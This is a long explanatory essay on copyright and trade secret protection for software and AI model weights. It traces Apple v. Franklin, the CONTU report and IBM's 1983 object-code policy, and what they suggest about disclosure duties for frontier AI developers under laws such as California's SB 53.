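# Copyright and trade secret protection for AI model weights, and what Apple v. Franklin (1983) suggests about disclosure duties

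## What copyright and trade secret law protect, and who can demand disclosure

Copyright and trade secret law are the main legal tools software companies use to keep rivals from taking their work. Copyright stops others from copying a program, and trade secret law stops them from stealing or leaking information that its owner keeps hidden. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), a US appeals court held that copyright covers a program even in binary form, which normally only a machine reads. Many software companies have since relied on both protections by selling the binary version and keeping the human-readable version to themselves.

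Companies that train artificial intelligence models own a new kind of valuable file, which holds a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Governments want to know how dangerous the most capable models are, and some now require the companies that train them, called frontier developers, to publish or report information. It is hard to tell whether the history of software is a guide to how much these companies will have to disclose, because that question combines two others, who may copy something and whom the state can force to reveal it.

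### Source code, object code and weights

Suppose a shop adds a delivery fee of five dollars to every order. A programmer could write this line in the language C:

`total = total + 5;`

That is source code, a program as people write and read it. A compiler, which is a translating program, can turn the line into three bytes for the processors found in most PCs:

`10000011 11000000 00000101`

The first two bytes make the processor add a number to the value in one of its storage slots, and the last byte is that number, 5, in binary. Code in this form is called object code, or binary code.

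A machine-learning engineer would go about the job differently. The engineer writes a formula with two unknown numbers, output = w × input + b, gives them arbitrary starting values, and runs a training program over past orders. Say w starts at 0.5 and b at 0, and the first order was 20 dollars before the fee and 25 after. The formula gives 10, which is 15 too low. The training program then raises each number in proportion to the error and to that number's influence on the result. With a step size of 0.001, w rises by 0.001 × 15 × 20 = 0.3, to 0.8, and b rises by 0.001 × 15 = 0.015. The formula now gives 16.015, which is closer. After many thousands of such corrections the two numbers might settle here:

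`0.9998   5.03`

These two numbers are weights, and with them a 20-dollar order comes out at 25.03. Nobody chose 0.9998 or wrote down the rule "add five". Large language models work the same way, but with billions of weights.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2021), in its manual for examiners, defines source code as instructions that a person writes in a programming language, and object code as the machine-language version, which people generally cannot read directly. The Office treats the two as one work in two forms. Weights have no human-written version. People choose the formula, the data and the step size, and the training program produces the weights. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an archive copy of a state law on frontier developers, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

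### Copyright

Under section 102 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, copyright protects original works of authorship fixed in a tangible medium. Originality is a low bar, and the House committee behind the 1976 Copyright Act wrote that the standard does not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit. Fixation is hardly more demanding. The committee intended it to cover works in words or numbers, on paper or magnetic tape, whether or not a person needs a machine to perceive them.

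Machine output can fail copyright's authorship requirement. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Computer Programs*, the Office will register HTML, the markup behind web pages, if a human wrote it and it is creative enough, but not if a website design program generated it. Whether model weights would be excluded on the same ground remains unsettled.

The owner of a copyright has the exclusive right to reproduce and distribute the work, to adapt it, and to perform or display it in public. The right stops at the expression. It does not extend to any idea, procedure, process or method of operation in the work, so the Copyright Office will not register a program's algorithm, logic or system design. A rival may study how a program behaves and write new code that does the same thing. According to WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the World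 Intellectual Property Organization, the rival who does so generally infringes nothing and gets a separate copyright in the new code. (The delivery-fee line would probably earn nobody a copyright. It is too short, and there are too few ways to write it.)

Copyright begins when the author creates the work. For work that employees do for an employer, which covers most commercial software, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright* gives a term of 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. A program that a company wrote and published in 1983 therefore stays under copyright until the end of 2078. At the time of Apple v. Franklin, the figures were 75 and 100 years. The owner keeps the copyright after publication, so source code on a public website is still protected, just as a published novel is.

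### Trade secrets

Information can be a trade secret without having an author. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 18* cover almost any business, scientific or technical information, and they specifically include programs and codes. The information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. In 1983 this protection came only from state law. Since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, owners can also sue under federal law.

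Trade secret law forbids misappropriation, which means getting a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage. Congress expressly excluded independent derivation and reverse engineering, which is working backwards from a product to learn how its maker produced it. A rival who discovers the secret independently may use and publish it.

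In the US Supreme Court's leading trade secret case, *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the secrets were methods for growing synthetic crystals that detect radiation. Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee, began its research in 1949 and by 1966 had spent more than a million dollars to grow a 17-inch crystal, which no one had done before. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements then left and formed or joined Bicron, which opened in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. A trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed, and the Supreme Court upheld that order. Harshaw won because its former employees had broken a confidence, and it would have had no case against strangers who worked out the method from a purchased crystal.

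Trade secret protection has no fixed term and lasts as long as the information stays secret. *The Copyrightability of Computer Software Containing Trade Secrets*, a mid-1980s note in the Washington University Law Quarterly, lists the two usual ways to lose it: poor internal security and unrestricted distribution. Wide circulation under contract does not necessarily end protection. One minicomputer maker gave maintenance diagrams to more than 6,000 customers and kept its trade secret because it had marked and restricted every copy. But according to the note, courts were unlikely to extend the same treatment to software sold in shops, where the seller could hardly get a confidentiality agreement from each buyer.

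An owner can hold both copyright and trade secret rights in one program, and the note recommends doing so. Trade secret law covers the ideas, which copyright does not protect, and copyright still protects the program's expression if the secret gets out.

### The patent bargain

Unlike trade secret law, patent law requires disclosure: the government grants the right to exclude others from a new, useful and non-obvious invention, and in return the inventor must describe it fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The term was 17 years from the grant when the Court decided *Kewanee* and is now generally 20 years from filing. During the term, a patent binds even someone who independently invents the same thing. After that, anyone may use the published description.

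The dispute in *Kewanee* was about this bargain. Harshaw had used its methods commercially for more than a year, so it could no longer patent them. If state law protected them anyway, indefinitely and without publication, inventors might have little reason to accept the federal terms. Chief Justice Burger answered for the majority that trade secret law gives much weaker protection, a "sieve" beside the patent's "barrier", so almost nobody with a patentable invention would choose it. Justice Marshall thought that unlimited secrecy would often be the better deal and would deprive the public of some disclosures, but he joined the result because Congress had never tried to close off the alternative. Justice Douglas, dissenting, objected that Harshaw had obtained a perpetual injunction without having to disclose its methods.

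For modern software, Marshall seems to have been closer to right. Fromer (2019), in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, argues that firms can now close the gaps in trade secret protection. A company that runs its program on its own servers gives customers no object code to take apart, and a machine-learning model that stays in-house is about as hard to reverse-engineer. Fromer acknowledges that researchers have reconstructed certain models by sending them queries and studying the answers. Patents are often unavailable. The European Patent Office does not grant them for computer programs as such, and according to the WIPO guide, the United States has no clear rule for distinguishing patentable software from the rest. Most AI developers are therefore left with copyright and secrecy, neither of which depends on publishing how their systems work.

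### Three audiences for disclosure

Companies can enforce all these rights against competitors, former employees and thieves. A legislature that orders a company to disclose information is in a different position, and much then depends on who may see it.

Public disclosure means information that a law requires a developer to publish, so rivals can read it too. Regulator access means that a public authority receives information or the use of a model and must keep what it learns confidential. Auditor access gives an independent private examiner the same information or use of a model, usually under a contract. California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, addresses all three. Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, by default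 every three months, of risks from their internal use of models.

Only public disclosure necessarily ends secrecy. Under a rule that the *Kewanee* Court took from nineteenth-century Ohio cases, a secret survives when its holder reveals it to someone "in confidence". Employees and licensees have always learned secrets on those terms. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement is in the same position and commits misappropriation by breaking it.

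A duty to disclose to a regulator has to come from statute. Federal agencies must answer requests from the public under the Freedom of Information Act, and the federal trade secret statute does not affect lawful disclosures under that Act. The Act's exemption for trade secrets protects companies, as does a criminal law against officials who reveal them. Marshall cited both in 1974. California likewise exempted the confidential summaries under SB 53 from its public records law. Without such an exemption, a competitor could obtain a company's report to a regulator through a records request.

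Regulators and auditors can also leak confidential information. A court may then award damages, plus up to twice that amount for wilful and malicious misappropriation, but it cannot make the information secret again. A company can therefore reasonably object to confidential access, though such access only risks the loss of secrecy that publication would make certain.

A company that publishes information loses trade secret protection only for what it publishes. A developer can release a summary of its safety tests and still keep its weights secret, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redactions. A software company that published its source code in 1983 would have lost trade secret protection for the code but kept the copyright. A developer that published its weights would also lose trade secret protection, and if copyright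 does not cover weights, it would have very little protection left.

A company that wants to resist disclosure must therefore look beyond copyright and trade secret law, and in the United States it usually turns to the Constitution. It argues that forced disclosure of a trade secret takes private property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. This argument, called a takings claim, works only if a trade secret is property. Douglas wrote in *Kewanee* that it is not, and that the law merely enforces a confidence. The Supreme Court addressed the question directly ten years later, in a case about pesticides.

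### From 1983 to AI: three claims

Anyone who uses Apple v. Franklin to predict what AI developers will have to disclose is relying on three claims:

1. Copyright in binaries made software more secret.
2. The form of legal protection decided what firms had to reveal.
3. The same will hold for weights.

The evidence conflicts on whether *Apple v. Franklin* led firms to keep source code secret. Once copying a binary was plainly illegal, a company could sell binaries widely while keeping the source code secret, but that proves little unless firms changed their conduct because of the ruling. *The Copyrightability of Computer Software Containing Trade Secrets*, written soon after the ruling, calls trade secrecy the most common form of legal protection for software, which suggests that the practice was already well established. Fromer writes that software businesses were long reluctant to rely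 on trade secrecy, partly because copyright and patents often protected their software instead. On that account, copyright was a substitute for secrecy, and firms later turned to secrecy more because software moved to servers than because of court rulings.

Copyright let firms sell programs without showing buyers the source code, which makes the claim about legal form easy to believe. But a firm with no duty to disclose to buyers may still have to disclose to a regulator. The claim should be tested on cases where an agency wanted a company's secrets for its own reasons, such as protecting health or market stability. If agencies obtained those secrets regardless of which right the company held, the form of protection mattered much less than claimed.

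The history of binaries applies to weights only if the two are alike in the respects that mattered in the 1980s. Both are long files that mean nothing to a reader, but software companies sold copies of their binaries, while a developer can keep its weights on its own machines and sell only the model's outputs. Someone who reads source code can, at least in principle, learn what a program will do, but can learn almost nothing from reading the weights of a large model. An official worried about dangerous capabilities may therefore have more use for test results, or for a chance to run the model, than for the weights themselves.

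## Apple v. Franklin and copyright in binary code

The law that Apple relied on in 1983 grew out of a dispute about player pianos. In 1902 Americans had between 70,000 and 75,000 player pianos, and manufacturers made at least a million perforated paper rolls for them. Each hole let air into a duct and sounded a note. White-Smith, a music publisher, owned the copyright in two songs and sued the Apollo Company for selling rolls that played them.

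The Supreme Court ruled against White-Smith in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). Justice Day defined a copy of a piece of music as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most of the testimony was that even the makers of the piano rolls could not read them as music, so Day treated the rolls as parts of a machine. He accepted that manufacturers might be getting the music for nothing, but thought Congress should fix that. Justice Holmes concurred because of the precedents, but added that the result gave copyright less scope than its purpose called for.

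On this view, a copy had to be readable by a person. A printed program listing qualified, but a program on magnetic tape probably did not. The Copyright Office began accepting programs for registration in 1964, but only if the owner had published the program and supplied a human-readable copy. According to CONTU's *Case for Copyright Protection for Programs*, part of a federal commission's report, the Office was unsure whether a machine-readable version was a copy at all.

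Congress dropped the readability test in the Copyright Act of 1976, which also covers works that people need a machine to perceive. The House committee wrote that it meant to eliminate the distinctions that came from *White-Smith*, and it counted programs among literary works. Congress had not yet decided how copyright should treat the use of protected works inside computers, so it kept the law on that point as it stood at the end of 1977 while it waited for the commission to report.

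### The CONTU report and Hersey's dissent

Congress had created the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) in 1974. *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives*, by CONTU's former executive director, gives a count of some 23 meetings and hearings and more than 100 witnesses. In CONTU's final report, of 31 July 1978, the majority advised Congress to state explicitly that copyright covers computer programs to the extent that they embody an author's original creation. It also wanted Congress to end the freeze and to allow anyone who rightfully holds a copy of a program to copy or adapt it for their own use.

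In CONTU's *Scope of Copyright in Programs*, the majority explained why object code deserved the same protection as source code. Each printed character in a program listing corresponds to magnetised areas on a tape, so anyone with the tape can reprint the program at will, as can anyone with a copy in a computer's memory. The majority ended copyright's reach at the point where the processor takes in the instructions one by one as electrical impulses, because the program can no longer be copied from them. Anyone may make a computer carry out an unpatented process, as long as they don't take another person's program to do it.

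The novelist John Hersey, in *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, called a finished program a machine-control element and compared it with a cam, the shaped part that drives a drill in and out. A cam can embody intricate instructions, such as advancing quickly while the hole is shallow, pulling back to clear the chips, and stopping at a set depth, but nobody would call it a literary work. Hersey accepted that copyright protects a programmer's written drafts, but he thought it should end once the program takes a form that can control a machine. Unlike a record player, which lets a listener hear the composer's music, a running program doesn't let anyone perceive the programmer's wording.

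Hersey's last point is a good one. The majority answered that a skilled person can still print out and read a program, which shows that object code can be a copy but hardly shows that anyone buys it to read. His proposed boundary had a problem, though. He offered Congress three places to draw it: when a compiler produces object code, when the program enters a computer, or earlier, when ordinary language is translated into a programming language. The last would have denied copyright to source code as well.

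Hersey and the majority also disagreed about secrecy, the part of their argument that matters most for predicting disclosure. In CONTU's *Copyright and Other Methods Compared*, the majority listed the drawbacks of trade secrecy: programmers redo work that others have kept secret, and buyers cannot easily compare products. Copyright would not take trade secret protection away from anyone, but the majority thought firms might use secrecy less because more programs were going to a mass market, where a secret is hard to keep. It also wrote that programmers would be free to read copyrighted programs and reuse the ideas in them, which assumes that the programs would be available in a readable form.

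Hersey expected firms to use copyright and trade secrecy together. The testimony had convinced him that the industry would never give up trade secrecy in exchange for copyright, and he pointed out that firms had seldom used the copyright system. Applicants had registered only 1,205 programs between 1964 and the start of 1977, 971 of them from IBM and Burroughs. He quoted Robert Nimtz of Bell Laboratories, who predicted that legal uncertainty would drive owners into "even deeper secrecy" through encryption, physical barriers and nondisclosure agreements. Hersey concluded that, with light requirements for deposit and disclosure, copyright would itself become "one more device of industrial security".

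He wrote this five years before *Apple v. Franklin*, and he was right that firms would keep relying on trade secrecy. That does not prove his stronger claim that copyright would make programs harder to access than they already were.

Commissioner Karpatkin also dissented, writing in the CONTU report that Vice-Chairman Nimmer shared a number of Hersey's doubts. Nimmer suggested protecting only programs whose use leads to copyrighted output. The majority replied that this would protect a text editor but not a program that monitors patients in intensive care, although both are equally the work of a programmer.

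Congress sided with the majority. On 12 December 1980 it amended the Copyright Act to define a computer program, almost word for word as the report had, as any series of instructions that a computer uses, "directly or indirectly", to produce a particular result. Congress also replaced the frozen section with a rule letting the owner of a copy make another to run the program or to keep as a backup. The definition mentions neither source code nor object code, but a computer cannot run source code until a compiler has translated it, so the word "directly" makes little sense unless the definition includes object code.

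### Data Cash and Williams

The 1980 amendment came too late for Data Cash Systems, which sold a hand-held chess computer. Its program was stored on a ROM (read-only memory), a chip that holds its contents permanently. JS&A began marketing a computer chess game in late 1978, and Data Cash sued. In *Data Cash Systems, Inc. v. JS&A Group, Inc.* (N.D. Ill. 1979), Judge Flaum ruled for JS&A. Following the piano-roll rule, he reasoned that a ROM is not a copy under the 1909 Act because nobody can see and read it with the naked eye. He also remarked that the 1976 Act would not have helped Data Cash.

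The ruling was a weak precedent from the start, since neither party had argued the point. On appeal in 1980, according to the text on the legal database vLex, neither side defended Flaum's reasoning, so the Seventh Circuit upheld the result on other grounds. In *Tandy Corp. v. Personal Micro Computers, Inc.* (1981), the Northern District of California treated his remark about the 1976 Act as a side comment and found that a program imprinted on a silicon chip falls easily within that Act.

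The Third Circuit considered whether copyright protects a program stored in a chip in *Williams Electronics, Inc. v. Artic International, Inc.* (1982), a case about the video game Defender. Artic conceded that copyright could protect source code, but argued that a copy must be intelligible to human beings, which a chip is not. In a passage reprinted in Digital Law Online's *Object Code*, Judge Sloviter replied that the statute's wording covers works that people can perceive only with a machine, and that protecting the program's text but not the chip would leave "an unlimited loophole" for infringers. She wrote this on 2 August 1982, three days after a trial judge in the same circuit had refused to protect Apple's programs.

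### Apple's case against Franklin

The Third Circuit's *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation* (1983) involved two companies of very different sizes. Apple had sold more than 400,000 Apple II computers and had annual sales of $335 million. Franklin had about 75 employees and had sold fewer than 1,000 of its ACE 100 computers by the time of the hearing. It offered the ACE 100 as a machine that would run software written for the Apple II. Independent programmers had written about 15,000 Apple II programs by 1983, according to Fisher (1983), in *Copyright*, a Villanova Law Review article on the case.

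Those were application programs, such as word processors and games. Operating system programs manage a computer's internal functions, and the ACE 100 needed ones that behaved like Apple's to run the applications. Franklin copied fourteen of Apple's. Autostart ROM, for example, made the machine ready for use when it was switched on, Applesoft translated instructions in the language BASIC into machine code, and DOS 3.3 controlled the disk drive.

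Apple's appeal brief, which Fisher quotes, described how Franklin copied Apple's programs. Franklin's chairman loaded the contents of Apple's chip into the memory of his own Apple computer, then wrote them onto a blank chip with a plug-in device. Franklin's head of engineering copied the disks with Apple's copying program. Neither method in this account required Apple's source code.

Franklin did not deny copying Apple's programs, and the evidence was strong. James Huston, an Apple programmer, had embedded his name in one program, and the name also appeared on Franklin's master disk. Franklin had changed eight bytes of Autostart ROM so that the screen showed "ACE 100" instead of "Apple II". Apple estimated that the programs had taken 46 man-months to produce and cost more than $740,000, excluding earlier versions and marketing.

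Franklin's factual defence was that it could not write its own compatible operating system. David McWherter, its vice-president of engineering, had spent 30 to 40 hours on the question in November 1981. Application programs call the operating system by jumping to specific locations in it, known as entry points. A compatible substitute must have the right routine at each entry point, and McWherter thought that Autostart ROM had too many of them for its length to leave room for different code. But he admitted that he had never tried to rewrite it, and that Franklin probably could have rewritten some of the other programs. Apple produced evidence that other companies had already written compatible operating programs.

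Apple sued on 12 May 1982 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying until the trial. The trial judge refused on 30 July. According to Fisher, the judge doubted that copyright protected the programs because it covers only material meant to communicate, while operating systems interact only with the computer, and because a ROM is a mechanical device, which belongs under patent law. After the *Williams* decision, Apple asked the judge to reconsider. The judge declined on 14 September because *Williams* had not dealt with operating systems.

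### The opinion of 30 August 1983

Judge Sloviter, who had also written the court's opinion in *Williams*, wrote for a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit. She held that a program is a literary work in both source code and object code, and that copyright forbids unauthorised copying of either. She relied on the 1976 Act's language about machines and on the word "directly" in the 1980 definition of a computer program. The trial judge had doubted that object code could be a literary work. Sloviter answered that the category is not confined to writing like Hemingway's, because the statute includes works expressed in numbers and numerical symbols.

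The court reaffirmed its holding in *Williams* that a ROM chip is permanent enough to meet copyright's fixation requirement. Apple claimed rights only in the program stored on the chip, not in the chip's design.

Franklin's main argument was that copyright could never cover an operating system, whatever its language or medium, because an operating system is a "process", "system" or "method of operation", all of which section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes. Franklin also relied on *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system did not give its owner the exclusive right to use the system.

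Sloviter agreed that copyright does not protect methods, but she held that Apple was not claiming one. Apple sought to protect only its particular instructions for starting a computer or reading a disk, and others could write their own. She also found Franklin inconsistent, since it accepted that copyright covers application programs, which tell the computer to do something just as operating systems do. Instructions for translating BASIC into object code are no more a "process" than instructions for helping to prepare a tax return. Perhaps the most convincing point, in her view, was that the 1980 definition does not distinguish between the two kinds of program.

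Franklin also quoted a passage in *Baker* about the purpose of publishing useful books. The Supreme Court wrote there that such books are published to communicate knowledge, and that copyright would defeat this purpose if readers could not use what they learned. Franklin concluded that copyright does not cover works with a purely practical use. Sloviter replied that the Supreme Court had rejected this reading in *Mazer v. Stein* (1954), which held that an article's intended use in industry does not bar copyright. This reasoning left no requirement that a work teach its readers anything.

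### The merger test

The remaining objection concerned what lawyers call the merger of idea and expression. If an idea can be expressed in only one way, or only a few ways, protecting the expression would also protect the idea, so copyright does not protect either. The delivery-fee line in the previous section, `total = total + 5;`, is an example. CONTU had applied this rule to software, saying that others may reuse specific instructions if these are "the only and essential means" of accomplishing a given task.

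The Third Circuit asked whether a programmer could write another program that performs the same function as Apple's. If so, Apple's program is one expression of the idea, and copyright protects it. Otherwise, the idea and its expression have merged, and copyright does not protect the program.

The result depends largely on how one describes the idea. Sloviter described it as the program's function, such as translating source code into object code, which can be done in many ways. A witness had told CONTU that some computers had hundreds of different programs for translating FORTRAN. Franklin described the idea as enabling a computer to run existing Apple-compatible software. That description leaves few choices, since every entry point has to be where other people's programs call it. Sloviter called compatibility "a commercial and competitive objective" that has no bearing on whether idea and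 expression have merged.

Her answer has some merit. By Franklin's account, Apple's copyright would have shrunk as the Apple II became more popular, because each new application would have tied rivals more closely to Apple's exact code. The drawback was that a strong copyright in the operating system gave Apple some control over which computers could run those 15,000 programs, most of which were written by people outside Apple.

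Later events partly support each side. IBM used the ruling against companies that cloned its PC, such as Eagle and Corona, and they stopped using IBM's BIOS, the start-up program in the machine's ROM. In 1984 Phoenix released a compatible BIOS that contained none of IBM's code, which let clone makers legally build almost fully compatible machines. So at least one such program could be rewritten. Franklin later sold computers that did not infringe Apple's copyright, but they were only partly compatible with the Apple II.

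Sloviter did not decide whether Apple's own programs passed the test. Franklin seemed to have conceded that it could rewrite some of them, but the trial judge had made no findings on the question, so she left it for him to decide if the parties pursued it.

### Irreparable harm and the settlement

A company seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it will suffer harm that money cannot repair. The trial judge had thought Apple could survive a period of copying better than Franklin could survive an injunction, which would have had a "devastating effect" on its business. The Third Circuit rejected this comparison. Courts presumed irreparable harm when a copyright owner showed that it would probably win, and Apple's investment would have been enough to show such harm even without the presumption. Sloviter added that if damage to the copier were the measure, a knowing infringer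 could build its business on infringement and then plead that business as a defence.

The appeals court reversed the refusal of the injunction and sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider, along with several matters the appeals court had not examined. Franklin claimed that Apple had published three of the programs without the copyright notice the law then required, and that Apple had misused its copyrights. It also challenged the registrations of eleven programs, because Apple had given the Copyright Office copies in object code, which examiners could not read.

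None of these questions came to trial. The appeals court refused to rehear the case on 23 September 1983. Franklin petitioned the Supreme Court and then withdrew the petition, which the Court dismissed on 4 January 1984, and the parties settled. *Apple v. Franklin* is therefore a ruling on what copyright can cover in principle, but no court found after a trial that Franklin had infringed Apple's copyrights.

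### What the ruling changed

Object code was already copyrightable in the years just before the 1983 ruling, although people often say that only source code was. That claim roughly describes official practice until 1978, when the Copyright Office insisted on human-readable copies and the *White-Smith* definition of a copy was still in force. By the time of the ruling, Congress had dropped the readability test, counted programs as literary works and defined a program in words that fit object code. The court in *Tandy* had applied the 1976 Act to a program on a chip, and *Williams* had settled the question in the Third Circuit, where Apple sued.

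The August 1983 ruling was new in its holding on operating systems, though a federal court in California had reached the same conclusion earlier that year in Apple's suit against Formula International. An appeals court affirmed the California decision in February 1984 (Nussbaum, 1984, *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation Puts the Byte Back into Copyright*). Nussbaum credits *Franklin* with stabilising the law, which seems fair, because a federal judge had called the question baffling as late as July 1982, and after the ruling software companies no longer had much reason to worry about it.

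If copyright in binaries led companies to keep software more secret, that incentive was mostly in place by the end of 1980, so a change in their behaviour that began in 1983 would need some further explanation.

The opinion did not require Apple to disclose anything, and it would not have excused Apple from a disclosure duty under another law. Franklin had not asked the court for the source code, and the four outside briefs came from three companies and a trade association. Apple had printed the source code of one of the programs, Autostart ROM, in the Apple II manual, so it depended on copyright alone to protect that program. Apple could keep the source code of the others secret and still sue over copied object code, the arrangement that IBM was moving towards in the same year. It is a separate question whether Sloviter's reasoning also covers model weights, which no programmer writes.

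### Australia and Canada

Two of the fourteen programs, Autostart ROM and Applesoft, also came before courts abroad. In Australia, Apple sued Computer Edge, which imported an Apple-compatible computer called the Wombat. The trial judge held in 1983 that neither source code nor object code was a literary work under the Copyright Act of 1968. The Full Court of the Federal Court unanimously disagreed with the trial judge about the programs, and a majority held that the Wombat's chips infringed Apple's copyright. On 6 May 1986, in *Computer Edge v Apple*, the High Court of Australia disagreed with the Full Court and held that programs in machine-readable form were not literary works under that Act. Hersey had urged a similar position on the US Congress.

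Canadian courts reached the same conclusion as the Third Circuit. In *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Mackintosh Computers Ltd* (1987), the defendants had duplicated the chips mechanically, without copying the assembly code that Apple's programmers had written. The Federal Court of Appeal held that a chip containing a program reproduces the program in a material form, and that copying the chip infringes the copyright.

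The High Court's ruling affected almost nobody except the two companies. Soon after the trial judge's decision in 1983, the Attorney-General, Gareth Evans, announced that the government would amend the law to protect software, and Parliament did so in the Copyright Amendment Act 1984. By the time the High Court ruled that the unamended 1968 Act did not protect object code, Australian software companies had been relying on the amended Act for almost two years.

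## IBM stops shipping source code

In the 1960s, a company that leased an IBM mainframe got most of its software at no extra charge. According to the book chapter *Intangible Machines*, manufacturers treated programs as a marketing cost. IBM reportedly spent $50 to $60 million on software for its System/360 computers and recovered the money through the price of the hardware. It also set up a users' group, SHARE (the Society to Help Avoid Redundant Effort), whose members exchanged more than 300 programs. Customers did not need legal protection for software they got free, but their programmers wanted the source code, which they used to find faults and adapt IBM's programs.

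Giving software away got IBM into legal trouble. Applied Data Research, which sold a program for drawing flowcharts, complained in 1967 that IBM was distributing a rival program for free, and sued in April 1969. The Justice Department filed its own antitrust suit that year. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for software from 1 January 1970.

Knight (1988), an IBM researcher, recalls in the online post *IBM policies on distribution of "source"* that IBM shipped source code for most if not all of its mainframe software until at least 1983. *IBM's Pragmatic Embrace of Open Source*, a legal column in Communications of the ACM, dates the end of routine distribution to 1978. IBM's own announcement fits Knight's date better because it treats many customers as still receiving source code.

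### The letter of February 1983

IBM (1983) told customers about the change in announcement letter 283-016, dated 8 February. It would review selected new programs, and selected new versions of old ones, individually. Some would come with source code and internal manuals as before. Others would come with part of this material marked "Restricted Materials of IBM", which customers could use only to connect their own programs, make modifications and track down faults. For the rest, IBM would supply only object code.

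IBM also changed the licence for all its programs to prohibit reverse compilation and reverse assembly, which translate object code back into a form that a programmer can read. The new terms applied automatically to existing customers from 1 September 1983.

IBM's stated reason was "increased protection of IBM's programming investment and technology". The letter does not mention copyright. In it, IBM promised that programs without source code would come with diagnostic aids and, where customers need them, "user exits", which are points where IBM's program calls a routine that the customer has written. A bank could use such a routine to check every job before it ran, without changing IBM's code. IBM expected this to make its software easier to service and to reduce customers' need to modify it.

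IBM initially listed ten programs that would contain some restricted materials. The letter names none that would come as object code only, although Knight remembers IBM announcing one, the database SQL/DS, around the same time. Channel Futures' *A Brief History of Free and Open Source Software Licensing* calls IBM the first large organisation to release code only in closed form, but that is doubtful. A programmer who worked at Carnegie Mellon recalls in a mailing-list post, *Standing on the shoulders of giants, free or not*, that unless they paid huge fees, most customers of the computer maker DEC got source code on microfiche at best, often without parts they needed to rebuild the program. The post gives no date, but the university had the first VAX, a computer that DEC introduced in 1977.

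### SHARE's objections

IBM explained the policy at a SHARE meeting in 1983. Knight, who attended, was glad not to be on the podium. The audience, mostly people who kept mainframes running, seemed hostile, and some passed around buttons with the slogan "When Source is Outlawed, Only Outlaws will have Source".

Five years later they were still complaining. *Session S987* (1988), an attendee's report from SHARE's August meeting, describes a "veritable multitude" of committees and task forces on the subject, and a survey that asked members how satisfied they were with IBM's products. Members most wanted the source code of four programs, including the operating system MVS and the data-management program DFP. They were happy with IBM's assembler, Assembler H, and never looked at its source code. IBM had put both DFP and Assembler H on its restricted list in 1983, so members' complaints apparently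 depended on how well they could manage without the source.

The attendee thought users wanted source code because IBM's documentation was shoddy and because they wanted to change the programs. IBM, in this account, wanted to protect its trade secrets and to stop customers' programmers from making changes. The attendee added that IBM ought to supply the source simply because its customers paid so much. But neither copyright nor trade secret law obliges a seller to show buyers how a product works, so customers had no legal right to the source and SHARE could only bargain for it.

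### Did copyright in binaries cause the change?

In a 2009 blog post, Rob Landley, an open-source programmer whose website hosts a copy of IBM's letter, gave two reasons why companies stopped sharing source code. The first is that by the early 1980s people owned millions of microcomputers built around the same few processors, so one binary could run on many machines. The second is that *Apple v. Franklin* extended copyright to binaries in 1983, when it had previously covered only source code.

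The dates are easier to judge side by side:

| Date | Copyright in binaries | The software business |
|---|---|---|
| June 1969 | | IBM announces separate prices for software |
| 1977 | | The Apple II, Commodore PET and TRS-80 go on sale |
| December 1980 | Congress adopts a definition of "computer program" that fits object code | |
| July 1982 | A trial judge refuses to stop Franklin's copying | |
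| August 1982 | *Williams* protects a program stored in a chip | |
| 8 February 1983 | | IBM announces its object-code policy |
| 30 August 1983 | The Third Circuit rules for Apple | |
| 1 September 1983 | | IBM's new licence terms take effect |

IBM made its decision more than six months before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have caused it. The new terms took effect two days after the ruling, but IBM had set that date in February.

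A weaker version of Landley's claim remains plausible. By February 1983 IBM could rely on the 1980 Act and on *Williams*, which may have made it feel safer selling binaries. However, most of the ten programs on its list belonged to mainframe operating systems or worked closely with them, and copyright in operating systems was still in doubt while Apple's appeal was pending. A cautious lawyer at IBM could have read the case law as a reason to hide source code in case copyright failed, and the letter is consistent with either motive.

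IBM's personal computer makes it even harder to explain the company's withholding of source code by copyright law. IBM printed the source code of the PC's BIOS in a technical manual in 1981, and did the same for the PC AT in 1984, after *Apple v. Franklin*. Since IBM published this code while withholding the source of other programs under the same law, the difference must come from the products.

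Landley's point about microcomputers explains little about IBM's programs, which ran on mainframes, but much more about companies such as Microsoft. *Microcomputers* (2025), a history of the industry, describes the three computers of 1977 as a break with the hobbyist market. People who bought a computer as an appliance had little use for source code. But Microsoft was already selling its BASIC for the Altair, a hobbyist machine, as object code on paper tape in 1975. Bill Gates complained in an open letter the next year that most users were copying it without paying. Microsoft had therefore closed its source before the law on binaries was settled. Secure copyright later gave such companies a better remedy against copying.

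For IBM, money is the more obvious explanation. IBM earned nothing directly from software it gave away, so it lost little by showing customers the source code. According to figures quoted in the Communications of the ACM column, IBM received almost no revenue from software before 1969, but by 1984 it earned more from software than all its competitors combined. In 1985 its gross margin was 70 per cent on software and 55 per cent on hardware. Separate pricing gave IBM software revenue to protect, but it cannot have been the immediate trigger, since 13 years passed between the first software bills and the letter.

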